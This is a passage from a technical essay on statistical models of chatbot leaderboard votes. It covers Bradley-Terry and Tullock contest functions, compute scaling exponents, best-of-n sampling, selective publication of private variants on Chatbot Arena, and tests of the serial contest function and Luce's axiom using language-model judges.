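There is good evidence that models' relative strengths depend on the prompt. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) fitted a version of Bradley-Terry in which each model's log-strength changes with the type of prompt. Among the ten models they compared from the 2025 Arena release, Qwen-Max ranked second for complex coding prompts but ninth for creative prompts, while Grok-4 ranked last for complex coding and first for creative prompts.

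Many other differences were too uncertain to interpret. For problem-solving prompts, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest estimated strength, but the 95% interval for its rank ran from first to eighth. In an older set of votes on five models, GPT-4-1106 clearly ranked first for prompts shorter than 240 tokens (the word fragments that models process). For prompts longer than 1,127 tokens, any order of the five was consistent with the data.

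Broad differences in topic do not seem to explain the multipliers. Bakshi and colleagues divided prompts into 20 topics and gave each model a separate strength for each topic. In the 2025 votes, this raised all three multipliers, with the one for versions rising from 1.24 to 1.46. Related models did tend to do well and badly on the same topics, which is the main feature of the example above, so differences between prompts within a topic could still contribute.

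Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that a single score can also misrepresent voters who want different things from a chatbot. They apply a condition called local stability to the top k places on a leaderboard, where k is now a number of places. For any model outside the top k, the share of users who prefer it to every model in the top k should be at most on the order of 1/k. For example, if the top ten models all write long answers, a large minority that prefers one model with brief answers to all ten has a reasonable complaint. Haghtalab and colleagues use LMArena data to show that Bradley-Terry rankings can violate this condition.

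The converted win probability can still be correct as an average. If 60% of voters always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, then 60% is a correct forecast that a randomly chosen voter will prefer A, but a poor one for almost any particular voter. Bakshi and colleagues could not separate the effect of differences among voters on the multipliers from the effect of similarity between answers.

### When to collect direct votes

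For two unrelated models, the converted probability is a good estimate of how Arena's voters would choose if the prompts resemble Arena's mix. Its interval should be wider than one that assumes a single strength per model fits the votes exactly. In Bakshi and colleagues' data, the variance around the fit was 1.71 times the expected variance in the older votes and 1.13 times in the 2025 votes, which widens an interval by about 31% and 6% respectively.

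For two versions or sizes of the same model, the conversion is a reasonable guide to which one is better but probably understates its lead. A 100-point gap on Arena's scale gives the stronger model a 64.0% win probability, and multiplying the gap by 1.19, the multiplier for versions, would raise this to 66.5%. The older multipliers were too large for newer models, so 66.5% is best treated as a rough upper estimate.

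Direct votes avoid the problem. Bakshi and colleagues simulated a lab that wants to know how often a new model beats an older sibling. The lab can spend its votes on battles against unrelated opponents and convert the resulting ratings, or on battles between the two siblings. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

| Decisive votes | Converted ratings | Converted ratings, with the true k | Direct votes |
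|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The error of the plain conversion levels off at about 2.5 points because more votes against other opponents cannot remove its bias. About 260 direct votes bring the typical error down to 3 points. These figures assume the multipliers from the older votes are correct, so the advantage of direct votes may be smaller for newer models. The 260 excludes votes without a winner, so if 44% of battles between two versions have no winner, the lab needs about 460 battles.

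The converted probability is therefore suitable for unrelated models and Arena-like prompts. Collecting at least 260 decisive direct votes is better when the models are siblings and a few percentage points would change the decision. It is also better when the users or prompts differ from Arena's, provided the votes come from those users and prompts.

A typical error of 3 points gives a 95% interval of about ±6 points. With that interval, winning 60% of direct votes is enough to show that a model is better than its sibling, but winning 53% is not. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points takes nearly 1,100 decisive votes.

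## Using measured effort such as compute or number of attempts

Votes alone leave the contest exponent r arbitrary, but an analyst who also knows how much effort went into each answer can estimate it. Effort x might be the compute used to train a model, the compute used on one prompt, or the number of attempts behind an answer. Unlike Bradley-Terry, the Tullock function then predicts that the log-odds of one answer beating another rise linearly with the logarithm of the ratio of their efforts, with slope r.

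### What the votes could rule out

Give each model a factor a, which stands for everything that measured effort leaves out. Then

log-odds of i over j = ln(a_i/a_j) + r ln(x_i/x_j)

If both answers come from the same model, the first term is zero and only effort matters. Suppose a model answers each prompt with 1, 4 or 16 units of computing, and people compare the answers in pairs, with ties dropped. The votes below are invented:

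| Comparison | Tullock prediction with r = 0.5 | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units against 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 16 units against 4 | 66.7% | 55% |
| 16 units against 1 | 80% | 71% |

Bradley-Terry fits these votes almost perfectly, with strengths of 1, 2 and 2.44. The Tullock function with a constant r does not, because r would have to be 0.5 between 1 and 4 units of effort and 0.145 between 4 and 16. With 1,000 votes per comparison, those two estimates are more than five standard errors apart, so the analyst would reject a constant r. This test requires at least three levels of effort, because two levels give only one estimate of r.

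The Tullock function also restricts how one side's effort changes the return on the other's. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) shows that, for any r, extra effort by the leading side reduces what the trailing side gains from its own next unit of effort. With r = 1 and efforts of 60 and 40, the trailing side's next unit adds about 0.60 percentage points to its chance of winning, but only 0.56 if the leader's effort rises to 80. Spillovers can reverse this effect. In one of the paper's examples, patents are weak and firms imitate the leader's research, which makes the trailing firm's own research more productive. If AI developers learn from each other's models in this way, a Tullock function that includes only each developer's own spending is the wrong model for any r.

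### Compute as effort

Suppose ratings rise by b points for every tenfold increase in training compute. In the Tullock function, ten times the effort adds 400r rating points, so r = b/400. If b = 100, r is 0.25. A model with ten times its opponent's compute then has odds of 10^0.25, or 1.78 to 1, and wins 64% of the time. With twice the compute, it wins 54.3% of the time, and it needs 81 times the compute for a 75% chance of winning.

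Fogelson, Brown and colleagues make the same connection in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) and give an interpretation from the philosopher Toby Ord. Each player holds a number of lottery tickets equal to its strength, and a single draw picks the winner. With r = 0.25, ten times the compute gives a player 1.78 times as many tickets.

Researchers have measured r directly in board games, where they control the training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs to play Hex on boards of different sizes, using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing itself. The rating of the strongest program at each level of compute rose by about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, matched all their AlphaZero agents against one another, 1,326 in Connect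 Four and 714 in Pentago, and found an exponent of 0.55 for both games.

| Setting | Points per tenfold compute | r | Win probability with 2 times the compute | With 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration with b = 100 | 100 | 0.25 | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| Hex | 500 | 1.25 | 70.4% | 94.7% |

Jones summarises the Hex result as a two-thirds chance of winning with twice the opponent's compute. Neumann and Gros point out that exactly two thirds would mean r = 1, while Jones's data imply an r of about 1.3. They do not know why the exponent is higher for Hex than for their games, but suggest that the type of game or the neural network design may be responsible.

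The straight line also holds only up to a point. In Connect Four, ratings stopped rising once the agents were within about 10 points of a perfect player, and Neumann and Gros left the agents beyond that point out of the fit. Ratings from chatbot votes could level off similarly on simple prompts, once voters can no longer tell the answers apart.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the approach to tasks with no opponent. It compares trained agents' scores on the same task as if they had played each other, and also fits a straight line to the resulting ratings against log compute.

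### The evidence from arena ratings

The evidence for chatbots is weaker. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight line to Chatbot Arena ratings and log training compute in February 2025, which explained more than 91% of the variance in the ratings. They do not state the line's slope in rating points, so the b = 100 above is only an illustration.

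The fit covers only "frontier" models, those that no model with less compute outscored. This rule guarantees that ratings never fall as compute rises, which makes a close fit less impressive. Pimpale and colleagues tested six ways to predict scores on other benchmarks, and the least accurate used this line to go from compute to arena rating and then to benchmark score. Its typical error was about 20 percentage points, compared with 9.5 when they started from the release date instead.

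Release date also predicted arena ratings well, which makes the slope hard to interpret. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute in large training runs doubles about every nine months, or grows tenfold in two and a half years. If the best rating rose by 100 points over that time, the fitted slope b would be 100 even if better algorithms had produced half the gain. For compute alone, r would then be 0.125, and a model with ten times the compute would win only 57% of the time.

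The line may not hold for the models of late 2026, because it uses only the compute from the first, largest stage of training and leaves out later training and the reasoning a model does before it answers. Developers had stopped publishing training compute for most leading models by early 2025, so an updated fit would depend heavily on outsiders' estimates.

If the line continued, a lead in compute growth would matter increasingly in direct battles. Suppose two developers start with equal compute, and one's quadruples every year while the other's doubles. After ten years the ratio is 1,024, and with r = 0.25 the leader wins 85% of their battles. Fogelson and colleagues note that win rates against a fixed opponent behave differently because they cannot exceed 100%. Both developers would eventually beat any 2026 chatbot almost every time.

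Compute used to produce an answer has its own exponent. In Jones's Hex experiments, ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the compute during play. Combined with the slope of 500 points, this implies an r of about 1.06 for compute during play, at least on the steep part of the curve, before the gains level off. Fogelson and colleagues describe the same pattern for language models, whose results improve with more compute per question over a wide range before returns diminish.

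### When the best attempt wins

Number of attempts is the one measure of effort for which we can derive r without any data. Suppose side A makes n attempts and side B makes m, all drawn from the same distribution of quality, and the side with the best attempt wins. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, and n of them belong to A. So

P(A wins) = n / (n + m)

This is the Tullock function with the number of attempts as effort and r = 1. It holds for any distribution if there are no exact ties. The best of n samples from one model therefore beats a single sample with probability n/(n + 1), which is 66.7% for two samples, 80% for four and 90.9% for ten. Doubling the number of samples adds 120 rating points. Jones notes that Hex programs behave much like this model, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute.

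Economists know the idea from research tournaments, in which firms work on the same problem and a sponsor rewards the best result. Richard Fullerton and Preston McAfee published a model of such tournaments in 1999. *Unifying Contests* (Fu and Lu, 2007) credits Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe with showing in 2003 that the Tullock contest is strategically equivalent to both this model and a model of patent races. Fu and Lu extended the result to contests with several prizes, using the same extreme-value noise as Jia's derivation.

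The research-tournament version also gives r a concrete meaning when effort is measured in money. If each attempt costs the same, the number of attempts is proportional to spending and r = 1. If the number of useful attempts grows only with the square root of spending, because contestants try the most promising ideas first, r = 0.5.

### A weaker model with more attempts

Extra attempts can make up for a weaker model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 91 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon in Arena's November list. If Carbon's strength is set to 1, DeepSeek's is 10^(−91/400), or 0.592. If DeepSeek answers twice and submits the better answer, its strength doubles to 1.184, and it wins 1.184/2.184, or about 54% of the time.

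Unlike the rule for equal models, this calculation assumes that one answer from Carbon is as good as the best of 1.69 answers from DeepSeek, which is true if the noise follows the extreme-value distribution. Normally distributed noise gives 52.9% instead.

The treatment of ties matters more. The 91-point gap comes from counting votes without a winner as half wins. With the 146-point gap estimated earlier for decisive votes, two attempts would give DeepSeek a 46% chance, and it would need three for a better than even chance.

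The result also depends on DeepSeek's two answers being independent, and they usually are not. If the model misunderstands a prompt, it may misunderstand it twice. For two equally strong models with normally distributed noise, let ρ be the correlation in quality between two answers that the same model gives to the same prompt. The better of two answers then beats the other model's single answer with probability

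3/4 − arcsin((1 + ρ)/2)/(2π)

where the arcsine is in radians. This is 66.7% if ρ = 0, 61.5% if ρ = 0.5 and 55.1% if ρ = 0.9. In the DeepSeek example with half wins, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the chance from 52.9% to 48.1%, so the second attempt no longer puts it ahead. Shared errors make no difference when both sides use the same model, because all the attempts at a given prompt are then still equally likely to be the best.

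Shared errors are easiest to see on questions with a right answer. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of half the questions correctly and no chance on the other half. It succeeds on 40% of single attempts. If every attempt had an independent 40% chance, two attempts would raise this to 64%, but here they raise it only to 48%, and more attempts can never raise it past 50%. Fogelson and colleagues report that when a checker can recognise a correct answer, the success rate often rises slowly like this over many attempts. They cite Schaeffer and colleagues, who attribute the shape of the curve partly to the mix of easy and hard questions. If all questions were equally hard, the failure rate would fall exponentially with more attempts.

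Somebody or something also has to pick the best attempt, and for open-ended prompts no checker is perfect. Suppose the selector picks the better of two answers with probability q, and is no more reliable when the difference is large. Against a single answer from the same model, the better answer wins two thirds of the time and the worse one wins a third, so

P(selected answer wins) = (1 + q)/3

A perfect selector gives a win probability of 66.7%, and a coin flip gives 50%. A selector that is right 75% of the time gives 58.3%. This reduces the rating gain from 120 points to 58 and lowers r from 1 to about 0.49. With that selector and independent answers, DeepSeek's chance against Carbon is about 46%, even with half wins and extreme-value noise. More attempts also create more chances for the selector to choose an answer that it scores too highly.

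### Private variants and lucky scores

Developers can also make repeated attempts at the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the one they preferred. It identified 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the same period. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team also tested some private variants of its own to measure the effect.

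The formula for attempts applies to the contest for the highest score. Suppose one company tests 27 variants, a rival tests one, and all 28 are identical. The company with 27 variants has a 27/28 (96.4%) chance of getting the highest score by luck alone, but its published model still wins only half of its battles against the rival's.

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so part of it is probably a real difference in quality.

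To separate improvement from luck, let τ be the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings and σ the standard error of each measured score. If both are normally distributed, the real part of the winning variant's lead over the average variant is, on average, the fraction

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The Aya-Vision-8B scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points. The highest of 27 values from a normal distribution is on average two standard deviations above the mean, so if all 27 variants are equally good, the published score is about 22 points too high. If their true ratings also have a standard deviation of 11 points, the winner appears 31 points above average, and half of that lead is real. Rating the chosen variant only on new votes removes the half due to luck and leaves the rest, because people do prefer that variant.

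Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their figures are inconsistent. Their summary gives about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and their main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. These gains would require scores that vary by 65 and 27 points. Both are well above the 11 points of noise in the Aya-Vision-8B scores, so such gains would have to come mainly from real differences between variants.

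Private testing gives a company more prompts as well as more scores. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles Arena's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of about 200 points on the Elo scale. The model really did improve on prompts of this kind, but the training helped little on other tasks.

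To limit these advantages, Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every variant's score permanently and let each company test no more than about three variants at once.

### Developers as contestants

A chatbot's developer might choose how much effort to put in to win a prize, but the chatbot itself does not. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who divide their investment among categories such as coding and mathematics. Each developer's payoff is its average win probability against the others, weighted by category, minus the cost of its investment. Investment produces capability through a function that can differ between developers, and the gap in capability determines the win probability.

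In one example, a developer's capability in a category equals a · log(1 + x), where x is its investment and a is its productivity in that category. With Bradley-Terry odds, its strength is (1 + x)^a, which is a Tullock function with a headstart of 1 and a separate exponent for each developer and category. Developer 1 has a = 1 in the first category and a = 1/4 in the second, and developer 2 has the reverse. If the categories count equally and investment costs 1/18 per unit, there is an equilibrium in which each developer invests one unit in its better category and nothing in the other. Each then wins two thirds of the battles in its better category and half overall.

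Similar developers can instead end up with similar strengths and weaknesses. Raman and colleagues prove that developers with identical production functions have an equilibrium in which they make the same investments. They also give a condition for a stable outcome, in which no developer wants to change its investment. Returns must diminish fast enough, which for the function above means that a is at most 1. Jia and colleagues mention that economists often impose the same limit on the Tullock exponent for the same reason.

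Raman and colleagues then examined Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations, from March 2024 to September 2026. They found that developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. When a developer replaced its top model, each additional 10 points in its gap to the best rival in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in that category. This estimate comes from 106 releases by 12 developers and corrects for unluckily low old scores, which make both the gap and the improvement look larger.

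The field also became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. A 53% reduction would turn a 100-point gap into a 47-point gap, lowering the leader's win probability from 64% to 56.7%. A longer list of models would narrow these gaps even if no developer caught up, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold. The rise in both-bad votes could also compress the ratings, though in the earlier example it shrank a gap by only 12%.

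In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer's models performed consistently above or consistently below what its overall level would predict. Cohere's models, for example, were always relatively strong in creative writing.

These patterns agree with the theory but do not provide an estimate of r, because Raman and colleagues did not observe what anyone invested. The researchers also do not claim that competition on the leaderboard caused the changes.

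### Obstacles to estimating r

Jia and colleagues describe three problems that economists face when they estimate contest functions, and all three apply to chatbots. The most basic is poor data on effort. Studies of war have used casualties or troop numbers as substitutes, but those leave out morale, intelligence and logistics. Compute also leaves out a good deal. In Pimpale and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in a software benchmark with a simple set of tools. The best public system built on the same model solved 62.2%, but it used better prompts and tools as well as more compute, and a measure of compute doesn't include those improvements.

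Random errors in measured effort make the estimate of r too small. Suppose the true gaps in log10 compute between models have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the errors in the estimated gaps have a standard deviation of 0.3, or about a factor of two in compute. The fitted slope is on average 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.3²), or about 74%, of the true slope, so a true r of 0.25 would be estimated as about 0.18.

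Results can also affect effort, which is a form of endogeneity. A basketball team that has already secured its place in the playoffs may stop trying. In a study of NBA games, Hao Jia therefore left out every game after 31 March and every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters. A reasoning model may similarly use more compute on harder prompts. If it loses more often on those prompts, extra compute will appear to lower its chance of winning. Economists often deal with endogeneity by using an instrument, a variable such as rainfall that affects the result only through its effect on effort.

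An arena could do better by assigning effort at random. For each battle, it could randomly choose a low or high computing budget for the same model and hide the choice from voters. Prompt difficulty and the model's other qualities would then be the same on average at both budgets.

Jia and colleagues still have to choose between formulas. Because the usual forms are so hard to tell apart, they suggest comparing them with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another. Choosing between the ratio and difference forms is much easier when effort is measured as compute, because compute varies widely and the two forms' predictions diverge as budgets grow.

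A wide range of effort also makes the estimate of r more precise. If the true r is 0.25, the standard error from 1,000 decisive votes is 0.09 when the budgets being compared differ by a factor of 2, and 0.02 when they differ by a factor of 16.

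## Comparing three or more answers with the serial contest function

For two answers, the Tullock function is another way to write Bradley-Terry. With three or more, an analyst must also assume how people choose from a larger set, and votes on pairs cannot test that assumption. Alcalde and Dahm's serial contest function rests on a different assumption from Tullock's. It also gives different win probabilities for chains of pairs, so ordinary arena votes can test part of it. There appears to be no published fit of the serial function to arena votes, so the serial calculations below are new. They use Arena's published ratings.

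### Three meanings of best-of-n

"Best of n" can mean that one model writes n answers and submits the best, that n people vote and the majority decides, or that a judge picks one winner from a menu of n answers by different models. For n = 3, Arena's November ratings give Gemini 4 Carbon quite different chances:

| Meaning of best-of-3 | Carbon's chance |
|---|---|
| Best of three Carbon samples against one answer from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.5% |
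| Majority of three votes between Carbon and DeepSeek | 68.8% |
| One winner from a menu of Carbon, DeepSeek and Granite 4.1 8B | 53.5% |

The figure for samples assumes independent answers, extreme-value noise and a perfect selector. All three figures use Arena's ratings, which count a vote without a winner as half a win, and so assume that people with no preference would choose at random.

### The majority of several votes

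Suppose Carbon has a 62.8% chance of winning each vote against DeepSeek, and three people vote independently. Carbon wins the majority if it gets all three votes or exactly two:

0.628³ + 3 × 0.628² × 0.372 = 0.688

Multiplying the contest exponent r by 1.5 has almost the same effect as taking a majority of three votes, and raises a win probability of 62.8% to 68.7%. For contests near 50%, a majority of three multiplies the log-odds by about 1.5, and a majority of five multiplies them by about 1.9. The match is less close for lopsided contests. A model that wins 90% of single votes wins 97.2% of majorities of three, but multiplying its log-odds by 1.5 gives 96.4%.

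The votes must be independent, which is doubtful when three people judge the same two answers. In the extreme case, everyone agrees on each prompt, and Carbon has the better answer to 62.8% of the prompts. The majority then chooses Carbon 62.8% of the time, no matter how many people vote.

Economists usually study a best-of-three contest as a series of battles in which the contestants can change their effort after each result. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, describe how a lucky early win can discourage both sides, because the side that is behind has little hope and the leader faces less resistance. Chatbots don't respond to the score, so the simple calculation is enough if the votes are independent.

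### The serial function

When three answers are compared, Luce's choice axiom and the Tullock function both give each answer a win probability equal to its share of the total strength. If we set Carbon's strength to 1, DeepSeek's is 0.592 and Granite's is 0.279. Carbon's share is then 1/(1 + 0.592 + 0.279), or 53.5%. DeepSeek's is 31.7% and Granite's is 14.9%.

The serial function divides the contest into steps. Rank the contestants from strongest to weakest, so that x_1 is the largest effort, and set x_(n+1) to zero. Then

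P(i wins) = sum from j = i to n of (x_j^a − x_(j+1)^a) / (j x_1^a)

where a is a positive exponent with a similar role to r. Corchón and Dahm (2008), in *Foundations for Contest Success Functions*, give this formula and describe it as one in which relative differences matter.

Suppose x^a is 10, 6 and 3 for three contestants. The top step, from 6 to 10, is 40% of the total height and belongs to the strongest contestant alone. The step from 3 to 6 is 30%, and the top two share it equally. All three share the bottom 30% equally. The strongest contestant therefore has a 40 + 15 + 10 = 65% chance of winning, the middle one 15 + 10 = 25%, and the weakest 10%. If 10, 6 and 3 were Tullock strengths, the chances would be 52.6%, 31.6% and 15.8%.

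Like the Tullock function, the serial function doesn't depend on the unit of effort. When a is close to zero, all contestants have nearly equal chances, and when a is very large, the strongest almost always wins. As with r, votes alone cannot determine a. Corchón and Dahm allow any positive a, while Deng and colleagues restrict it to values below 1, which gives extra effort diminishing returns.

The serial function violates Luce's axiom. In the example, raising the middle contestant from 6 to 8 reduces the strongest contestant's chance from 65% to 55% but leaves the weakest contestant's chance at 10%. The odds between the strongest and the weakest therefore depend on who else is competing. Corchón and Dahm call a contest function "regular" if a contestant's chance always falls when any rival makes more effort. The example shows that the serial function is not regular with three contestants,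 although it is with two.

### Where the steps could come from

The formula can be interpreted as a judge setting a random quality bar between zero and the strongest answer's x^a, with every height equally likely, and then picking at random among the answers that clear it. With values of 10, 6 and 3, the three steps correspond to the three ranges where the bar can fall. It has a 40% chance of being above 6, where only the strongest answer clears it, a 30% chance of being between 3 and 6, where two answers do, and a 30% chance of being below 3, where all three do.

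This resembles the threshold that voters seem to apply when they reject both answers as bad, except that here at least one answer always passes. It is hard to believe as a literal description of voters. DeepSeek could beat Carbon only on a coin flip after both had passed. For Carbon to win 62.8% of battles, both would have to pass in 74.4% of them, and voters who could choose a tie would presumably do so in all of those battles. But the average share of ties in Chen and colleagues' log was 18.7%.

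Corchón and Dahm offer two other justifications. In one, the contestants do not know what kind of judge they will face. Suppose there are two contestants, and each judge multiplies the second one's strength by some factor before comparing it with the first one's. For half of all judges, the factor is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and for the other half, its reciprocal is. If the strengths are 1 and 0.5, the second contestant wins only when the factor exceeds 2, which happens a quarter of the time. The serial function with a = 1 also gives 25%.

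This account lets voters differ in taste, which is more realistic than a coin flip. But Corchón and Dahm show that with three contestants, a judge with a single uncertain trait is hard to reconcile with standard contest functions. If the judges are arranged in a line, for example, contestants at opposite ends don't compete for the same judges, so a small change in one's effort doesn't affect the other's chance of winning.

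Corchón and Dahm's other justification treats the probabilities as shares of a prize. Each contestant claims a fraction of the prize equal to its strength divided by the highest strength. With strengths of 1 and 0.5, the claims add up to 1.5, so each contestant gives up 0.25, leaving them with 0.75 and 0.25. With strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, however, each would have to give up 0.2, leaving the weakest with −0.1. Corchón and Dahm avoid this by rescaling the claims when they compare neighbours in the ranking, which again gives the serial function. There is no obvious reason why voters comparing chatbots should follow this principle of fair division.

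### A different rule for chains of pairs

With two contestants, i the stronger and j the weaker, the serial function reduces to

P(j beats i) = (x_j/x_i)^a / 2

Under the serial contest function, twice the weaker answer's chance of winning equals the ratio of its strength to the stronger answer's. These ratios multiply along a chain of answers, whereas under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply.

On Arena's ratings, Carbon beats DeepSeek 62.8% of the time and DeepSeek beats Granite 68.0% of the time, so the chances of an upset are 37.2% and 32.0%. Doubling these gives 74.4% and 64.0%, and their product is 47.6%. Half of that is 23.8%, so the serial function gives Carbon a 76.2% chance against Granite, compared with 78.2% under Bradley-Terry.

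If the first two probabilities were known exactly, this difference of two percentage points would equal two standard errors with about 1,700 votes between Carbon and Granite. A test with that many votes would detect the difference only about half the time, and raising the chance to 80% would take about 3,400 votes. If all three probabilities have to be estimated from new votes, reaching two standard errors takes about 4,400 votes per pair. Arena averages only about a hundred votes per pair, but a test could combine many triples.

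More lopsided chains are easier to test. In the earlier example, where A beats B and B beats C, each 90% of the time, the serial function gives C a 2% chance of beating A, compared with 1.2% under Bradley-Terry. Between 800 and 1,300 votes are enough to distinguish the two at two standard errors.

Existing votes already provide some evidence about the serial function, which predicts that a battle between two closely matched models will be more lopsided than the product rule implies from their results against a much weaker opponent. Suppose x^a is 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.6 for a common opponent. Under the serial function, A beats B 55% of the time, A beats the opponent 70% of the time, and B beats the opponent 66.7% of the time. The last two results and the product rule give A a 53.8% chance of beating B. A's log-odds against B are 1.30 times as large in direct battles as in this indirect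 estimate.

For the 20% of unrelated pairs with the smallest rating gaps, Bakshi and colleagues found a slope of 1.08, so direct results were only slightly more lopsided than indirect ones. The slope predicted by the serial function depends on the common opponent and falls to 1.10 if that opponent has an x^a of 0.8. This comparison suggests that Bradley-Terry is closer to the data unless most common opponents were close in strength to the pair, but a proper test would fit the serial function to all the votes.

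### A menu of three models

An analyst who wants serial probabilities for a menu must first find the strengths that fit the serial function. Using Bradley-Terry strengths instead is an easy mistake to make, because both formulas take one positive number per model. For the menu of Carbon, DeepSeek and Granite, the results are:

| Model | Luce and Tullock | Serial, matched to pairs | Serial, with Bradley-Terry strengths (wrong) |
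|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 53.5% | 54.9% | 65.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.7% | 29.3% | 25.0% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 14.9% | 15.9% | 9.3% |

The wrong column comes from putting 1, 0.592 and 0.279 directly into the serial formula with a = 1. Those inputs also give Carbon a 70.4% chance against DeepSeek alone, but the ratings imply 62.8%. No other value of a gives the right probability for every pair, because matching the ratings requires an a of about 0.56 for Carbon against DeepSeek and about 0.65 for Carbon against Granite.

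The matched column uses the doubled upset chances. Carbon's serial strength is 1, DeepSeek's is 0.744 and Granite's is 0.744 × 0.640 = 0.476. Granite gets 0.476/3, or 15.9%. DeepSeek gets the same amount plus half the step from 0.476 to 0.744, for a total of 29.3%. Carbon gets DeepSeek's share plus the full step of 0.256 from 0.744 to 1, for a total of 54.9%.

This column matches the two neighbouring pairs and derives the result for Carbon against Granite from them. If the analyst instead matches the two pairs that include Carbon, the shares are 55.5%, 29.9% and 14.5%. In both versions DeepSeek, the middle model, has a slightly smaller share than under Luce's axiom. If the results for the neighbouring pairs were known exactly, distinguishing the serial function from Luce's axiom at two standard errors would take about 1,400 votes on this menu.

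A menu with one strong answer and several weaker ones is a much better test. Suppose Carbon faces several unrelated models, each of which it would beat 78.2% of the time in a pair:

| Weaker answers on the menu | Carbon's chance, Luce | Carbon's chance, serial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| 3 | 54.5% | 67.3% |
| 10 | 26.4% | 60.4% |

Under Luce's axiom, each additional answer lowers Carbon's chance of winning, and enough weak answers can reduce it almost to zero. Under the serial function, weaker answers share only the steps they reach, so Carbon keeps the top step, worth 56.4%, however many of them there are. With three weaker answers, about 60 votes would separate the two predictions at two standard errors if the pairwise probability were known exactly. Normally distributed noise would give Carbon about 58% against the same three answers, so a result slightly above Luce's 54.5%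 would not be evidence for the serial function.

### An experiment with near-copies

Neither function allows for similarity between answers. Economists often use buses to illustrate this well-known difficulty with Luce's axiom. Suppose half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus. If an otherwise identical blue bus starts running on the same route, we would expect the bus passengers to split between the two buses and about half the commuters to keep driving. Under Luce's axiom, a third of commuters would choose each option instead.

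Bakshi and colleagues tested whether something similar happens with chatbots. Arena's battles have only two answers, so they used language models as judges. Eight inexpensive models, including several closely related pairs, answered 200 English prompts from Arena. Four judge models then chose the best answer from menus of two or three, making 138,400 judgments.

The main comparison involved two siblings, S1 and S2, and an outsider, T. The judges chose from a menu of S1, S2 and T, and from a menu where U, an unrelated model about as strong as S2, replaced S2. If S2 takes votes mainly from its sibling, the odds of T over S1 should be higher on the menu with S2 than on the menu with U. Bakshi and colleagues measured the change in log-odds across 16 combinations of siblings and outsiders. They rotated the order of the answers because judges can favour a position.

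| Judge | Shift pooled over prompts | Shift within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.13 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.07 | −0.10 |
| Average | +0.10 | +0.03 |

The pooled average has a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.16, so the effect is real for these judges, but it is small. If T and S1 were equally popular on the menu with U, a shift of +0.10 would give T 52.5% of the votes for T or S1 on the menu with S2.

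The within-prompt average has an interval of −0.03 to 0.09, which includes zero. It compares choices among the same answers to the same prompt, so it is the stricter test of Luce's axiom. The pooled result can show a shift even if every individual choice obeys the axiom. Suppose again that half the prompts ask for code and half for poetry, with these strengths:

| Prompt | S1 | S2 | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
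| Code | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Poetry | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

Every pair of models is evenly matched on average. When judges choose among S1, U and T, Luce's axiom gives S1 37.1% of the votes across both kinds of prompt and T 31.4%. If S2 replaces U, S1 gets 31.4% and T gets 37.1%. S2 is strong on the same prompts as S1, so it takes votes from S1 on the prompts where S1 would otherwise have won most of them. This produces a shift of +0.33 even though similarity has no direct effect on a judge's choice.

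Bakshi and colleagues found evidence of this pattern. Across prompts, the correlation between two models' success was 0.35 for versions of the same model and 0.27 for different sizes, but only 0.09 for unrelated models. This probably accounts for part of the pooled shift, but it may not account for all of it, because two judges still showed a clear shift within prompts.

### Why the serial function cannot explain the shift

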